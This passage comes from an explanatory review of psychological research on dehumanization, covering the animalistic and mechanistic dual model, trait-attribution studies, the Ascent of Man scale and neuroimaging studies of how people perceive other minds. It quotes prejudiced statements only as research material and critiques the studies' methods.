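The mind survey grouped pride and embarrassment under experience, while infrahumanization researchers treat such emotions as uniquely human. The word "agency" causes more confusion. Gray and colleagues used it for planning, self-control and thought, while Haslam uses "individual agency" for acting from one's own will and places it under human nature. People who see an accountant as disciplined but machine-like therefore attribute plenty of agency to the accountant in Gray's sense and little in Haslam's.

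The most important difference between experience and human nature concerns pain, which is at the core of experience, along with hunger and fear. The core of human nature is warmth, curiosity and sociability, and we can think someone cold and incurious without doubting that a broken leg hurts them. So the strong correlation between experience and reluctance to harm doesn't necessarily extend to human nature. Conversely, Haslam describes racist writings that portrayed "savages" as both brutish and unusually tolerant of pain, and early writings that said the same of people with cognitive disabilities. These writers likened people to animals while denying them experience, although most people readily accept that animals feel pain.

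### Groups that fit the model, and cases that strain it

Two forms of dehumanization are worth distinguishing only if people can show one without the other. In *Attributing human uniqueness and human nature to cultural groups*, Bain, Park and colleagues (2009) studied Anglo-Australians and ethnic Chinese people. In one study, 200 participants attributed values and traits to Australians and Chinese people, and in another, 151 participants attributed emotions to them. Participants also rated how far each characteristic was unique to humans and how far it was part of human nature.

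Anglo-Australians attributed less human nature to Chinese people than to Australians, but more human uniqueness. These two results would contradict each other if humanness were a single scale. Chinese participants attributed less human uniqueness to Australians, but their judgments of human nature varied between traits, values and emotions. A third study, with 54 participants, found similar patterns using an implicit method.

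Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, think that stereotypes explain these results better. Both groups of participants tended to describe Australians as relatively low in uniquely human traits and Chinese people as relatively low in human nature traits, even when describing their own group. They may have shared the common stereotype of Chinese people as clever, disciplined and reserved. It would be odd to say that people who call their own group reserved are denying its humanity.

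Loughnan and Haslam (2007), in *Animals and androids*, used a timed sorting task to measure associations between social groups, traits, animals and machines. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Animals and Androids*, undergraduates saw each word for less than a second and had to decide whether it belonged to one of a pair of categories. The students associated business people with uniquely human traits, such as "organised" and "polite", and with words like "android" and "computer". They associated artists with human nature traits and with words like "cattle" and "primates".

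This is good evidence that people link restraint with machines and spontaneity with animals. But students who pair "artist" with "primate" a little more easily than they pair "business person" with "primate" don't necessarily think less of artists. Both groups have a respectable place in society, and it isn't clear that either receives less moral concern. Haslam accepts this and presents the finding as evidence that people subtly dehumanize groups they have no prejudice against. Someone who reserves the word "dehumanization" for a denial of moral standing could equally conclude that the model covers harmless stereotypes.

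The moral stakes are much clearer for hospital patients, but the model fits them less well. Critics of modern medicine complain that it standardizes treatment, trusts test results over what patients say they feel, and treats patients as passive bodies. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz accused his profession of treating people as defective machines. Haslam uses these complaints to illustrate mechanistic dehumanization, though he reports no ratings of patients. But a surgeon who refers to "the gallbladder in room six" probably doesn't believe that her patient is cold, rigid and shallow. A trait questionnaire would not detect her inattention, because she would describe the patient correctly when asked.

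The dehumanization of sexualized women fits both forms at once. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists seven elements of objectification that closely match mechanistic dehumanization, including using someone as a tool, treating her as interchangeable with others of her type and ignoring her feelings. Other feminist writers argue that many cultures associate women with nature, animality and childishness, which matches the animalistic form. Haslam says that both can happen together, for example in violent pornography, because the two senses of humanness are independent. But In-Mind reports that both men and women attribute more human nature traits to women than to men. So a general stereotype of women as warm and emotional doesn't stop people from treating a particular woman as an object.

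### Earthquake victims

Researchers have also asked whether each form reduces moral concern. In *Human-itarian aid?*, Andrighetto, Baldissarri and colleagues (2014) studied Italians' attitudes to people in Haiti and Japan, which had suffered earthquakes in 2010 and 2011. In a preliminary study, 54 Italians rated how typical 28 traits were of each nation. They rated uniquely human traits as more typical of Japanese people than of Haitians (4.76 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale) and human nature traits as more typical of Haitians (4.25 against 3.49). General liking for one nation can't easily explain the result, because the researchers matched the two sets of traits for pleasantness and included unflattering words, such as "cold" and "impulsive", in both.

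In the main study, 90 students rated statements about either Haitians or Japanese people. Statements like "Some aspects of Haitian life are typical of a backward culture" measured animalistic dehumanization, and statements like "Haitians are cold" measured mechanistic dehumanization. The students also rated how warmly they felt about the nation from 1 to 100. A week later they read about the earthquake, then reported how much the victims' suffering moved them and how willing they were to take actions such as signing a petition.

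| Average on a seven-point scale | Haitians | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Animalistic dehumanization | 3.81 | 2.76 |
| Mechanistic dehumanization | 2.94 | 4.17 |
| Empathy | 4.60 | 3.95 |
| Willingness to help | 4.29 | 3.45 |

Students were 0.40 points less willing to help Haitians for each additional point of animalistic dehumanization, while mechanistic dehumanization made no detectable difference. Their willingness to help Japanese victims was 0.55 points lower for each additional point of mechanistic dehumanization, and animalistic dehumanization made no detectable difference. These figures control for how warmly the students felt about each nation. Reduced empathy accounted for much of the connection in both cases.

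The evidence that the two forms are separate is weaker than these results suggest. Only 47 students answered about Haitians and 43 about Japanese people, and the coefficients have standard errors of about 0.2. Among students who read about Japan, animalistic dehumanization had a coefficient of −0.18, which is not significantly different from zero but may not be significantly different from −0.55 either. The study is also correlational. Andrighetto and colleagues found no support for a model in which low empathy causes dehumanization, which then reduces helping, but with so few participants this is only weak evidence against it.

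The scales may also partly measure dislike, since agreeing that a culture is "backward" or that a people is "cold" is insulting, and controlling for a single rating of warmth may not remove all of that dislike. Dehumanization also doesn't explain why students were 0.84 points more willing to help Haitians than Japanese people, since they dehumanized both nations to a similar degree, though in different ways. Andrighetto and colleagues mention that a country's wealth affects how much aid it attracts, and Japan is far richer than Haiti.

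### Palestinians and Jewish Israelis

In 2013, Bernhard Leidner, Emanuele Castano and Jeremy Ginges published research on mechanistic dehumanization among Palestinians and Jewish Israelis living through violent conflict. As we saw earlier, participants favoured punitive justice when they regarded the other side as machine-like. Enock and colleagues explain that the researchers asked participants how compassionate they believed members of the other side to be. Those who thought the other side more compassionate were also more supportive of resolving the conflict peacefully rather than violently.

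Unlike a petition for earthquake victims, this concerns people whom the participants might want to harm. But compassion is admirable, and Enock and colleagues suggest that participants who attributed it to the other side may just have liked that side more. A more practical explanation is that someone who thinks the enemy has no compassion has reason to expect negotiations to fail and forgiveness to go unreturned, even if they regard the enemy as fully human.

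### Corrupt, jealous and human

Enock and colleagues extended this objection beyond compassion, arguing that the traits in the dual model, like the emotions on many infrahumanization lists, are mostly admirable. To test this, they first had to show that people consider some bad traits distinctively human.

Haslam's original list left out several obvious candidates, including jealous, selfish and corrupt. Enock and colleagues asked 30 people to rate sixty traits, about half of them undesirable, on how much they applied to humans compared with other species, with robots and with angels. A score of +50 means that a trait applies only to humans, 0 that it applies equally to humans and the comparison group, and −50 that it applies only to the comparison group.

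| Trait | Compared with other species | Compared with robots | Compared with angels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 39.0 | 28.8 | 42.3 |
| Cultured | 38.3 | 34.2 | 16.4 |
| Jealous | 23.4 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Rational | 23.3 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Kind | 10.4 | 34.3 | −13.4 |

People see humans as more cultured than animals but also more corrupt, and as kinder than robots but also more jealous. Enock and colleagues conclude that people's idea of humanness depends on what they compare humans with. Haslam found two senses of humanness by asking two questions, while Enock and colleagues found three by asking three. Their point is fair for the comparison with machines but weaker for human nature, which Haslam defined without any comparison. People can think robots lack a trait without thinking it is fundamental to humans.

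The researchers then ran seven preregistered experiments with 130 people each. Three took place in Britain around the 2019 general election, when the country was divided over leaving the European Union. Leave and Remain supporters rated how typical distinctively human traits were of each side. The first experiment used ten desirable traits, such as "cultured", "moral" and "wise", and ten undesirable ones, such as "corrupt", "bitter" and "cruel". The pretest had shown the two sets to be equally distinctive of humans as opposed to animals. Participants rated their own side higher on the desirable traits and their opponents higher on the undesirable ones. Overall, they did not attribute significantly fewer human traits to their opponents.

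The second experiment produced the same result with traits that robots lack. In the third, which used traits that distinguish humans from angels, participants attributed far more of these human traits to their opponents (44.3 out of 100) than to their own side (18.4). Yet participants in all seven experiments placed the outgroup lower on the Ascent scale, so attributing more human traits to a group is not the same as seeing it as more human.

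In the other four experiments, participants were either right-wing supporters of leaving the European Union, who judged immigrants and UK nationals, or people who had never been to prison, who judged convicted criminals and people with no criminal history. This time the lists also included traits that humans share with animals or robots. The dual model predicts that participants will deny an outgroup distinctively human traits more than shared ones. Enock and colleagues found instead that participants mostly attributed good traits to their own group and bad ones to the outgroup, whether or not the traits were distinctively human. In one case, participants rated immigrants only slightly higher than UK nationals on bad traits shared with robots, and the difference was not significant.

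These experiments are a serious problem for any study that measures dehumanization with flattering words alone, but they are less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The undesirable traits "shared with other species" were uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated, stupid and inflexible. Participants attributed more of these to immigrants and criminals, which Enock and colleagues interpret as a sign of dislike. Yet calling someone uncultured and unrefined denies them culture and refinement, which is what Haslam means by animalistic dehumanization, so the result fits both accounts.

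When Enock and colleagues combine the data on immigrants and criminals, they find that participants rated their own group higher overall on both uniquely human traits and traits shared with animals. The two gaps differed significantly, and the evidence for a gap was stronger for the uniquely human traits. Enock and colleagues don't accept this as support for the dual model, because the model predicts no gap for shared traits. Infrahumanization researchers, who subtract one gap from the other, would count the difference as a small effect.

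### Correlating humanness with typicality

Jeroen Vaes, an infrahumanization researcher at the University of Trento, objects to measuring humanness with a few traits that other people have rated in advance. People disagree about which traits are human, and their answers can depend on whom the traits describe. In *Dehumanization after all*, Vaes cites an experiment in which he and Maria Paola Paladino told participants that certain traits were typical of either their own group or another group. Participants judged the same traits more human when they believed the traits were typical of their own group.

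Vaes therefore asked each participant to rate how typical each of Enock's sixty traits is of the average UK national and of the average immigrant, how human it is, and how positive it is. For each participant, he then calculated whether the traits they considered typical of a group were also the ones they considered human. Suppose that Ana, from the previous section, rates just five traits in this way, on a scale from 1 to 11.

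| Trait | Human | Positive | Typical of own group | Typical of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Corrupt | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Emotional | 6 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Calm | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Stupid | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each column averages 6. To correlate two columns, we subtract 6 from every number, multiply the results row by row, add them up and divide by 40, which is the sum of the squared differences in every column. For humanness and Ana's own group:

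(4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 0 × −4 + −2 × −2 + −4 × 0) / 40 = 24 / 40 = 0.6

The same calculation gives 0.2 for her neighbours. Both values are above zero, so the traits Ana thinks typical of either group tend to be ones she thinks human. But she also thinks positive traits are more human, with a correlation of 0.6, so the result could reflect how much she likes each group. The traits she thinks typical of her neighbours are more positive (0.6) than those she thinks typical of her own group (0.2).

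A partial correlation removes this influence. We subtract the part of the correlation that positivity can account for, then rescale the result:

Own group: (0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.2²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.48 / 0.78 ≈ 0.61

Neighbours: (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = −0.16 / 0.64 = −0.25

Ana thinks better of her neighbours than of her own group, but her neighbours still score lower on humanness. Vaes calculated both scores for every participant, transformed them to make their distribution more regular, and tested whether they differed on average.

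He ran two preregistered studies, each with 127 UK residents after exclusions. Participants rated humanness by comparison with other species in one study and with robots in the other. The table gives the average partial correlations.

| | Compared with other species | Compared with robots |
|---|---|---|
| UK nationals | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Immigrants | −0.03 | −0.003 |

The difference between the groups was significant in both studies. Vaes calls it moderate for the comparison with animals and small for the comparison with robots. Like Ana, the participants described immigrants in more positive terms than UK nationals, probably because most of them were left-wing. In the study that recorded participants' politics, only the 22 right-wing participants preferred their own group. But participants of all political views associated human traits more with UK nationals than with immigrants.

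Dislike can't explain this result, since most participants felt none. This counters the simplest version of the social preference account. But the correlations are tiny. Even a correlation of 0.08 means that humanness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how typical people think a trait is. Participants slightly preferred human traits when they described UK nationals, but showed no clear tendency either way when they described immigrants, for whom the correlations were not significantly different from zero.

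The difference also came mostly from negative traits. For these, the correlation was 0.09 for UK nationals and −0.06 for immigrants in the comparison with animals, and 0.03 and −0.11 in the comparison with robots. For positive traits, there was a small difference in the comparison with animals and almost no difference in the comparison with robots. Vaes suggests that people excuse their own group's flaws as "only human", which fits the research on how people describe themselves.

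Ana's ratings suggest another explanation. Her neighbours score low largely because she thinks they are emotional and not corrupt. If she instead rated them very corrupt and not at all emotional, their score would rise from −0.25 to 0.61, the same as her own group's. The index would then show no dehumanization, although she would think much worse of them. Similarly, left-wing participants who consider their own country arrogant, corrupt and controlling would give it a high score for humanness, because people rate all three traits as highly unique to humans. Vaes's method controls for how positive a trait is but not for the content of stereotypes, so it can't distinguish seeing immigrants as less human from just attributing different faults to them. He also didn't measure whether participants with a larger gap cared less about immigrants' interests.

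## Openly rating groups as less human

Vaes had to calculate two correlations for every participant to find out which group they associated more with human traits, whereas Kteily and colleagues asked participants directly. Some people still openly portrayed others as less than human, although many psychologists had assumed that hardly anyone would. Football fans in Europe were throwing bananas at black players, and a founder of Hungary's ruling party had called the Roma animals who should not be allowed to exist. If people express such views in public, some of them should also do so in a survey.

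### The picture and the question

The Ascent scale uses the well-known "Ascent of Man" picture, a row of five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor on all fours at the left to a modern human at the right. The figures in between are increasingly upright, and a spear over the shoulder represents early culture. The researchers left out colour and detail so that participants would not associate the early figures with darker-skinned people.

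Participants read that "some people seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals". They then move a slider under the picture, from 0 at the left end to 100 at the right, to show "how evolved you consider the average member of each group to be". The dehumanization score is the ingroup's rating minus the outgroup's. Someone who rates their own group 95 and the outgroup 80 scores 15, and so does someone who rates them 60 and 45, despite having a much lower opinion of both. Kteily and colleagues got much the same results when they used the outgroup's rating alone.

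The low ratings don't seem to be caused by the instructions, although the instructions almost encourage participants to rank people. When 96 Americans saw the scale without instructions, they rated Muslims 77.5 on average. With the instructions, the average was 77.6.

### Who rated whom

Kteily and colleagues ran seven studies in the United States, Britain and Hungary. In the first, 172 Americans rated thirteen groups, including their own. They rated Americans at 91.5, and Europeans (91.9) and Japanese people (91.1) about the same. They rated Chinese people (88.4), South Koreans (86.9) and Mexican immigrants (83.7) significantly lower, and Arabs (80.9) and Muslims (77.6) lowest.

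The later studies focused on groups that the researchers expected people to dehumanize. The table shows the gap between the two ratings in five of these studies.

| Who rated whom | Average gap | Median gap | A quarter of participants had at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 Americans, Arabs | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
| 160 Americans, Arabs | 9.4 | 0 | 12.8 |
| 345 Americans, Arabs, after the Boston bombing | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
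| 128 Britons, Muslims, after the Woolwich murder | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| 906 Hungarians, Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |

The averages are misleading on their own. In all three American samples, at least half of the participants rated Arabs as high as Americans or higher, so an average gap of ten points comes from a minority who rated Arabs much lower. In Hungary, most participants placed the Roma far down the scale, and the average rating was about 50, the middle of the picture.

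The last study was about the Islamic State, or ISIS, which was beheading captives at the time. A separate group of 437 Americans, who saw no instructions, rated ISIS members 38 points below Americans. The 300 participants in the main study gave similar ratings.

Researchers have since used the scale for many other groups. *Methodological and Theoretical Investigations of the Ascent of Human Scale* (Johnson, 2023) lists studies in which participants gave low ratings to short people, heroin users and political opponents. In one of the studies, Kersbergen and Robinson found that people in the United States, Britain and India rated obese people as less evolved than others. Participants were also more willing to donate to a charity for animals than to one for obese people, but their Ascent ratings did not predict whether they would donate.

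### Support for hierarchy

Social dominance orientation is a person's support for hierarchy between social groups. Psychologists measure it with a two-part questionnaire, with one part on dominance, including statements like "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups", and the other on opposition to equality.

In the first study, Americans who scored higher on dominance tended to rate outgroups as less evolved (a correlation of 0.42). Neither opposition to equality nor self-reported empathy, such as often feeling tender and concerned for the less fortunate, made a detectable difference to the ratings.

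Kteily and colleagues later pooled data from the 1,669 participants who had answered both the Ascent scale and an infrahumanization questionnaire. Dominance correlated at 0.41 with the Ascent scale and at only 0.15 with infrahumanization. They take this as evidence that blatant and subtle dehumanization have different psychological roots. That may be so, but part of the 0.41 correlation probably arises because the two measures use similar questions. People arrange groups from lower to higher on the Ascent scale, and they report whether they think some groups are superior on the dominance questionnaire.

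### Visas, donations and drone strikes

The researchers also tested whether the scale is a better predictor of how people treat an outgroup than the subtle measures are. They entered the Ascent scale, infrahumanization, the two trait measures and sometimes a timed sorting task into the same regression. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations an outcome changes when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

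In one study, 130 Americans decided what share of visas should go to Arabs and to four other groups. They also read about police who took an Arab teenager to the station for shoplifting and sent his white friend home, and they divided a 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston bombing and civilians hit by drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. The wider a participant's Ascent gap, the fewer visas they gave Arabs (−0.40), the less the arrest upset them (−0.23) and the less they donated to the drone victims (−0.22). Infrahumanization predicted only how many visas they gave Arabs (−0.21).

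Low ratings of Arabs might simply reflect dislike, so the researchers also asked participants how warmly they felt about each group. Once they controlled for this, the scale still predicted participants' responses on visas and the arrest, but no longer predicted donations. In a similar study with 160 Americans, the link with donations was only marginally significant after controlling for prejudice, and the link with support for torture and for bombing whole countries was no longer significant.

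The results from the other countries are stronger. Hungarians who considered the Roma less evolved wanted to spend less on integrating them and supported more discrimination in schools, jobs and housing. They also felt less compassion for Roma children threatened at school by football hooligans. These results held after the researchers controlled for dislike. In Britain, low ratings of Muslims predicted support for drone strikes and harsh counter-terrorism, even when the regression included a six-item measure of prejudice.

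The study of ISIS measured behaviour by letting participants sign petitions, write a note of support to American soldiers, and divide a grant between two projects in Muslim communities in the United States. One project would build schools and libraries, and the other would pay for policing and surveillance. Kteily and colleagues reasoned that people who see a group as animals will try to control its members and won't see the point of educating them. Participants with a wider Ascent gap did give more to surveillance, after controlling for dislike. But dislike was measured by a single rating of warmth, as in the earthquake study, and someone who simply considers ISIS very dangerous would also have reason to choose surveillance.

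The Ascent scale clearly outperformed the trait measures, but the comparison was not quite fair. Four months after the first survey, 57 of the participants who had rated Arabs answered the questions again.

| Measure | Correlation between the two surveys |
|---|---|
| Ascent scale | 0.60 |
| Infrahumanization | 0.46 |
| Human nature traits | 0.24 |
| Human uniqueness traits | −0.02 |

If people's scores on a measure don't predict their own scores four months later, they are unlikely to predict anything else. The trait lists also contained as many unflattering traits as flattering ones. The British election experiments showed that people tend to deny good traits to a group they dislike and attribute bad ones to it, so these biases largely cancel out on a balanced list. The Ascent scale has no such balance, so dislike can lower the rating directly. The scale may therefore predict hostility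 better partly because its ratings already reflect more of that hostility.

### After Boston and Woolwich

Two months before the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, Kteily and colleagues measured a gap of 10.8 points between ratings of Americans and Arabs. The gap was 15.6 points between 11 and 16 days after the attack, and 10.1 points six months later. Infrahumanization did not change significantly, and the trait measures were about the same after the attack as six months later.

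Different people took part each time. The larger gap after the bombing came more from Americans rating their own group higher than from their rating Arabs lower. But participants who had suspected Islamic terrorism three days after the attack rated Arabs lower (a correlation of −0.33) and did not rate Americans any higher.

Participants also rated their agreement with a tweet calling for every Muslim to be wiped off the earth. The Ascent gap predicted agreement strongly (0.51), even after the researchers controlled for how threatening participants found Arabs. Few people agreed, though, and the average answer was 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

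A month later, two British converts to Islam murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London. Within five days, the researchers surveyed 128 non-Muslim Britons, who rated Muslims 21 points below British people. Kteily and colleagues write in their abstract that blatant dehumanization "spikes" after "incidents" of violence, in the plural. But only the Boston study shows a rise, because they had no British ratings from before the murder.

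### Both sides of the Gaza war

Theories of dehumanization have mostly concerned powerful groups that dehumanize weaker ones, as in slavery and colonization. Bruneau and Kteily (2017), in *The Enemy as Animal*, asked whether weaker groups also dehumanize powerful ones. They surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza, in which Palestinians suffered far more casualties.

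Israelis and Palestinians dehumanized each other to an extreme and comparable degree. In preliminary results that Kteily and colleagues reported in 2015, Palestinians rated Israelis about 35 points below themselves, a wider gap than Hungarians put between themselves and the Roma. On both sides, people who rated the other group further below their own were more hostile, even after the researchers accounted for political ideology, and the link was about equally strong. According to Johnson, Israelis who rated Palestinians lower were more willing to accept collateral damage to win.

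Since the surveys took place during the fighting, we can't tell from them whether the ratings contributed to the hostility or the war produced both. But they show that people don't need power over a group to rate it as less than human. Johnson's experiments support this. He made some Canadians feel more powerful than others, and in another study he measured how powerful people generally felt. Neither was related to their Ascent ratings, although earlier studies with subtle measures had linked power to dehumanization.

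### Dehumanization and dislike in the brain

Ascent ratings typically correlate with dislike at between 0.5 and 0.6, which is high enough to suggest that they measure the same thing. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) argue in *Denying Humanity* that dehumanization and dislike are distinct, because either can occur without the other. We attribute less agency to children and dogs than to adults but are very fond of them. Europeans who admired "noble savages" felt warmly towards people they considered primitive. We may also dislike a brilliant, arrogant colleague without doubting that he is fully human.

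To test this, the researchers scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow. In the scanner, participants rated ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on how evolved each group was, how much they disliked it, how different it was from themselves, and how alike its members were.

Activity in the left inferior parietal and left inferior frontal cortex varied with ratings of how evolved a group was, but not with the other ratings. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex varied specifically with liking. The left inferior frontal cortex responded strongly to animals and low-status human groups, and more weakly to high-status groups. In an earlier study by Jack and others, the same part of the brain was more active when people saw someone described as behaving like an animal, for example by drinking from a puddle.

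This is good evidence that people don't set the slider simply by how they feel about a group, but weaker evidence about what they do instead. Judging how rich each group is would presumably also produce a different pattern from judging how likeable it is, even though judging wealth isn't dehumanization. Bruneau and colleagues acknowledge that some of the activity may reflect features of the rating scales, or participants' worries about how their answers would look.

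### What a rating means

Johnson calls the picture popular but inaccurate. Species branch off from common ancestors rather than advancing towards modern humans, and today's apes are our relatives, not our ancestors. All living people belong to one species and have been evolving for equally long, so the question, taken literally, has the same correct answer for every group.

Probably few participants take the scale literally. Bruneau and colleagues think that most use it as a metaphor, to say that some groups are superior in morality, civilization or intelligence. Landry and colleagues have since tested this interpretation. The metaphor can also mean different things to different participants. One who looks at the spear may be thinking about technology, another may find a group's customs barbaric, and a third may just want to insult the group.

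Technology can't be the whole explanation. Palestinians were rating a richer country with a far stronger army, and Americans put South Koreans below Austrians. The study of ISIS gives a better idea of what participants had in mind, because they also rated its members on descriptions such as "lacking self-restraint, like animals" and "mechanical and cold, like robots". The researchers combined these into a scale of animalistic dehumanization and a scale of mechanistic dehumanization, which correlated with the Ascent gap at 0.45 and 0.39. Of the individual descriptions, the gap correlated most strongly with seeing ISIS as immature, irrational and backward, and hardly at all with seeing its members as passive.

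A low rating mostly seems to mean "uncivilized". This is close to what Haslam means by animalistic dehumanization, but people can give such a rating without doubting anyone's humanity. In one of Johnson's studies, Canadians rated Americans significantly lower than Europeans. He suggests that they were thinking of the American response to Covid and the storming of the Capitol in 2021. These Canadians probably disapproved of how Americans had behaved rather than considering them partly animal.

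Some participants may also misunderstand the task. Johnson describes a study by Markowitz and Slovic, who told people that they had just dehumanized a group and asked them why. A fair number wanted to take back their ratings, and some said they had not realized what the ratings implied. They may have been honestly confused, or just embarrassed.

To test whether people understand the scale, Johnson randomly gave 84 Canadians one of three versions of the instructions. One was close to the original, another used the word "humanness" and didn't mention evolution, and the third included an explanation that psychologists use the scale to study blatant dehumanization. The wording made no significant difference to the ratings of the six groups, and he concludes that people understand what they are being asked to rate.

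The experiment is weak evidence. Each version had only about 28 readers, and the overall effect of wording was close to significant (p = 0.08). Every version also included the same picture, so none fully removed the idea of evolution. Most importantly, participants didn't rate any outgroup significantly lower than Canadians. With so little dehumanization to begin with, the experiment couldn't show whether clearer instructions would reduce it.

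Other changes to the scale have had mixed results. Izydorczak and others moved the slider's starting position, showed the groups one at a time and changed the order of the questionnaires, and none of this affected the ratings. But when Markowitz and Slovic had people choose one of the five figures instead of moving a slider, people dehumanized less. Some people who will rate a group at 85 apparently won't choose a figure that isn't a modern human.

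A group's rating can also depend on which other groups are on the list. In two experiments with about 180 students each, Johnson varied how much Arabs stood out from the other groups. This had no effect when the list included Canadians, the students' own group. When he removed Canadians, students rated Arabs lower if Arabs stood out strongly. Without their own group as a reference point, participants seem to judge an outgroup partly by the other groups listed, so it is risky to compare ratings from studies with different lists.

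Finally, people who object to the question can put every slider at 100, whatever they think. Petsko and others asked American liberals and conservatives to rate Arabs on the Ascent scale, and conservatives gave much lower ratings. The participants then looked at pairs of blurred faces and repeatedly picked the one that looked more Arab. The researchers used these choices to reconstruct how each group pictures an Arab face. Other people judged the faces reconstructed from liberals' choices to be no more human than those from conservatives' choices.

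## Failing to notice or consider another person's mind

People who rate a group on the Ascent scale have to think about that group, at least briefly. A surgeon who calls her patient "the gallbladder in room six" may not think about his mind at all during the ward round, and no rating scale would reveal this.

### Judging a mind and overlooking it

Waytz and Schroeder (2015), in *Overlooking others*, distinguish two ways of denying someone a mind. In dehumanization by commission, people judge that someone has less of a mind than others do, which Schroeder elsewhere describes as believing that the person's capacities for agency and experience are deficient. In dehumanization by omission, people hold no such belief because they never consider the person's mind.

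The neuroscientist Lasana Harris has mostly studied failures to consider another person's mind. In *Why Economic, Health, Legal, and Immigration Policy Should Consider Dehumanization* (2014), he argues that people normally think about other minds without prompting, and that this is how they recognize someone as deserving empathy and protection. He calls the failure to do so "dehumanized perception". Researchers first looked for it in reactions to groups such as the homeless, and later in reactions to ordinary people. Social Science Space's *Seeing Others as Fully Human* (2015) reports that when people "purchase" athletes in a fantasy sports league, brain regions involved in thinking about people become less active. Harris explains that the buyers dehumanize the players to calculate their worth. If that counts as dehumanization, then dehumanization is very common and often harmless.

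Failure to consider another person's mind is hard to measure because asking participants about someone's mind makes them think about it. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs, such as brain activity, how people recognize faces, and the words they use to describe others.

### Photographs of homeless people and drug addicts

The best-known study of this kind is Harris and Fiske's *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (2006). It builds on the stereotype content model, a theory that people judge social groups on warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can act on its intentions). According to the model, groups that seem to lack both provoke disgust, which people can also feel towards objects. Harris and Fiske predicted that people would not fully process members of these groups as people. They looked for evidence in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind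 the forehead that is usually more active when we think about a person than about an object.

Ten Princeton undergraduates lay in a scanner and looked at 48 colour photographs of people from eight groups, each for six seconds. After each photograph, they chose which of four emotions they felt most. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex responded to at least one of the first three kinds of photograph in the table. The last column gives the size of the response in those parts to each kind, on a scale from 0 to 1.

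| People in the photographs | Expected emotion | How often students chose it | Size of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | Pride | 70% | 0.47 |
| Rich people, business professionals | Envy | 52% | 0.57 |
| Elderly people, disabled people | Pity | 83% | 0.52 |
| Homeless people, drug addicts | Disgust | 64% | 0.34 |

The first three kinds of photograph significantly increased activity in the region compared with a cross on a blank screen, but photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not. These last photographs also produced the strongest response in the amygdala, which other studies have linked to fear.

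But a response can miss the threshold for significance without being absent. The response to homeless people and drug addicts was the smallest of the four, but it was not zero. The comparison in the table also favours the other groups, because the researchers chose parts of the brain that responded to those groups. With only ten participants, all of these figures are imprecise.

Even a clear drop in activity would not show that the students had denied anyone a mind. Thinking about people usually activates this region, but other things can also change its activity. Harris and Fiske say they don't claim it serves only social thinking. They also mention that it responds when people think about themselves, and a Princeton student may see more of herself in an Olympic athlete than in a drug addict. She may also pay less attention to a photograph that she finds unpleasant. The disgust photographs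 also differed from the others in visual complexity. Most importantly, the researchers asked the students only about their own emotions, so they couldn't check whether those with less activity had thought less about what the person in the photograph was feeling.

A second study with twelve other students used objects that provoke the same four emotions, such as vomit, an overflowing toilet and a sports car. Only the enviable objects activated the region, and only slightly. Students explained that when they saw a stack of money, they envied the wealthy person they imagined, not the money. This fits the idea that the region responds to people, but the study can't show whether disgust makes people think less about a person's mind, because most of the objects produced no activity for disgust to reduce.

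In *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, Harris and Fiske later replicated the weaker response to such groups. They also tried to counteract it by having some participants judge what food each person would like instead of estimating the person's age. This is a sensible approach to omission, since guessing whether a man likes carrots requires briefly considering him as someone with preferences. In their first paper, they describe a related result in White participants looking at Black faces. The amygdala and the insula, another region connected with disgust, responded when participants sorted the faces into categories, but not when they treated each face as an individual.

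### Detecting a mind and then attributing one

Mentalizing means working out what someone else thinks, wants or feels. Vaes and colleagues divide it into two phases in their proposed account of where in the process people can overlook another person's mind.

In the first stage, the perceiver detects whether there is a mind at all, and this detection is all-or-nothing. A coffee cup or a floor tile gives no sign of a mind, so the process stops there. A face or another sign of life can be enough to start it.

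In the second, the perceiver attributes mental capacities to the other person to some degree. That degree depends partly on what the perceiver sees, such as the shape of the face or how prominent the eyes are, and partly on what the perceiver already knows and wants, including whether the person belongs to their own group.

On this account, mind denial happens only in the second phase, when the perceiver has already detected a mind and then attributes less to it. A perceiver can therefore see someone as human and as less than human at once without contradiction. Vaes and colleagues say that this can happen because the perceiver is unwilling or unable to work out what the other person is thinking, which is close to omission, or because the perceiver applies earlier beliefs about them, which is close to commission. The surgeon, then, detects her patient's mind but gives it no further thought.

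### Dolls among human faces

To test this account, Vaes and his colleagues recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small changes in voltage. EEG can track activity to within thousandths of a second, so it can separate an early phase from a later one, but it is poor at showing where in the brain the activity occurs.

The researchers used an "oddball" task, in which a rare picture interrupts a series of common ones. The common pictures were human faces. The oddballs were doll-like faces, which the researchers made by blending each human face (30%) with a doll's (70%). Participants had to say whether each face was a human or an avatar. The researchers then examined two responses:

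- The N170 is a dip in voltage about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears. It is larger for human faces than for objects or animal faces, and the researchers used it as a sign that the participant had detected a mind.
- The P300 is a rise in voltage that peaks between about 250 and 500 milliseconds. It is larger the more an oddball stands out from the other pictures, and the researchers used it to measure how much mind the participant attributed.

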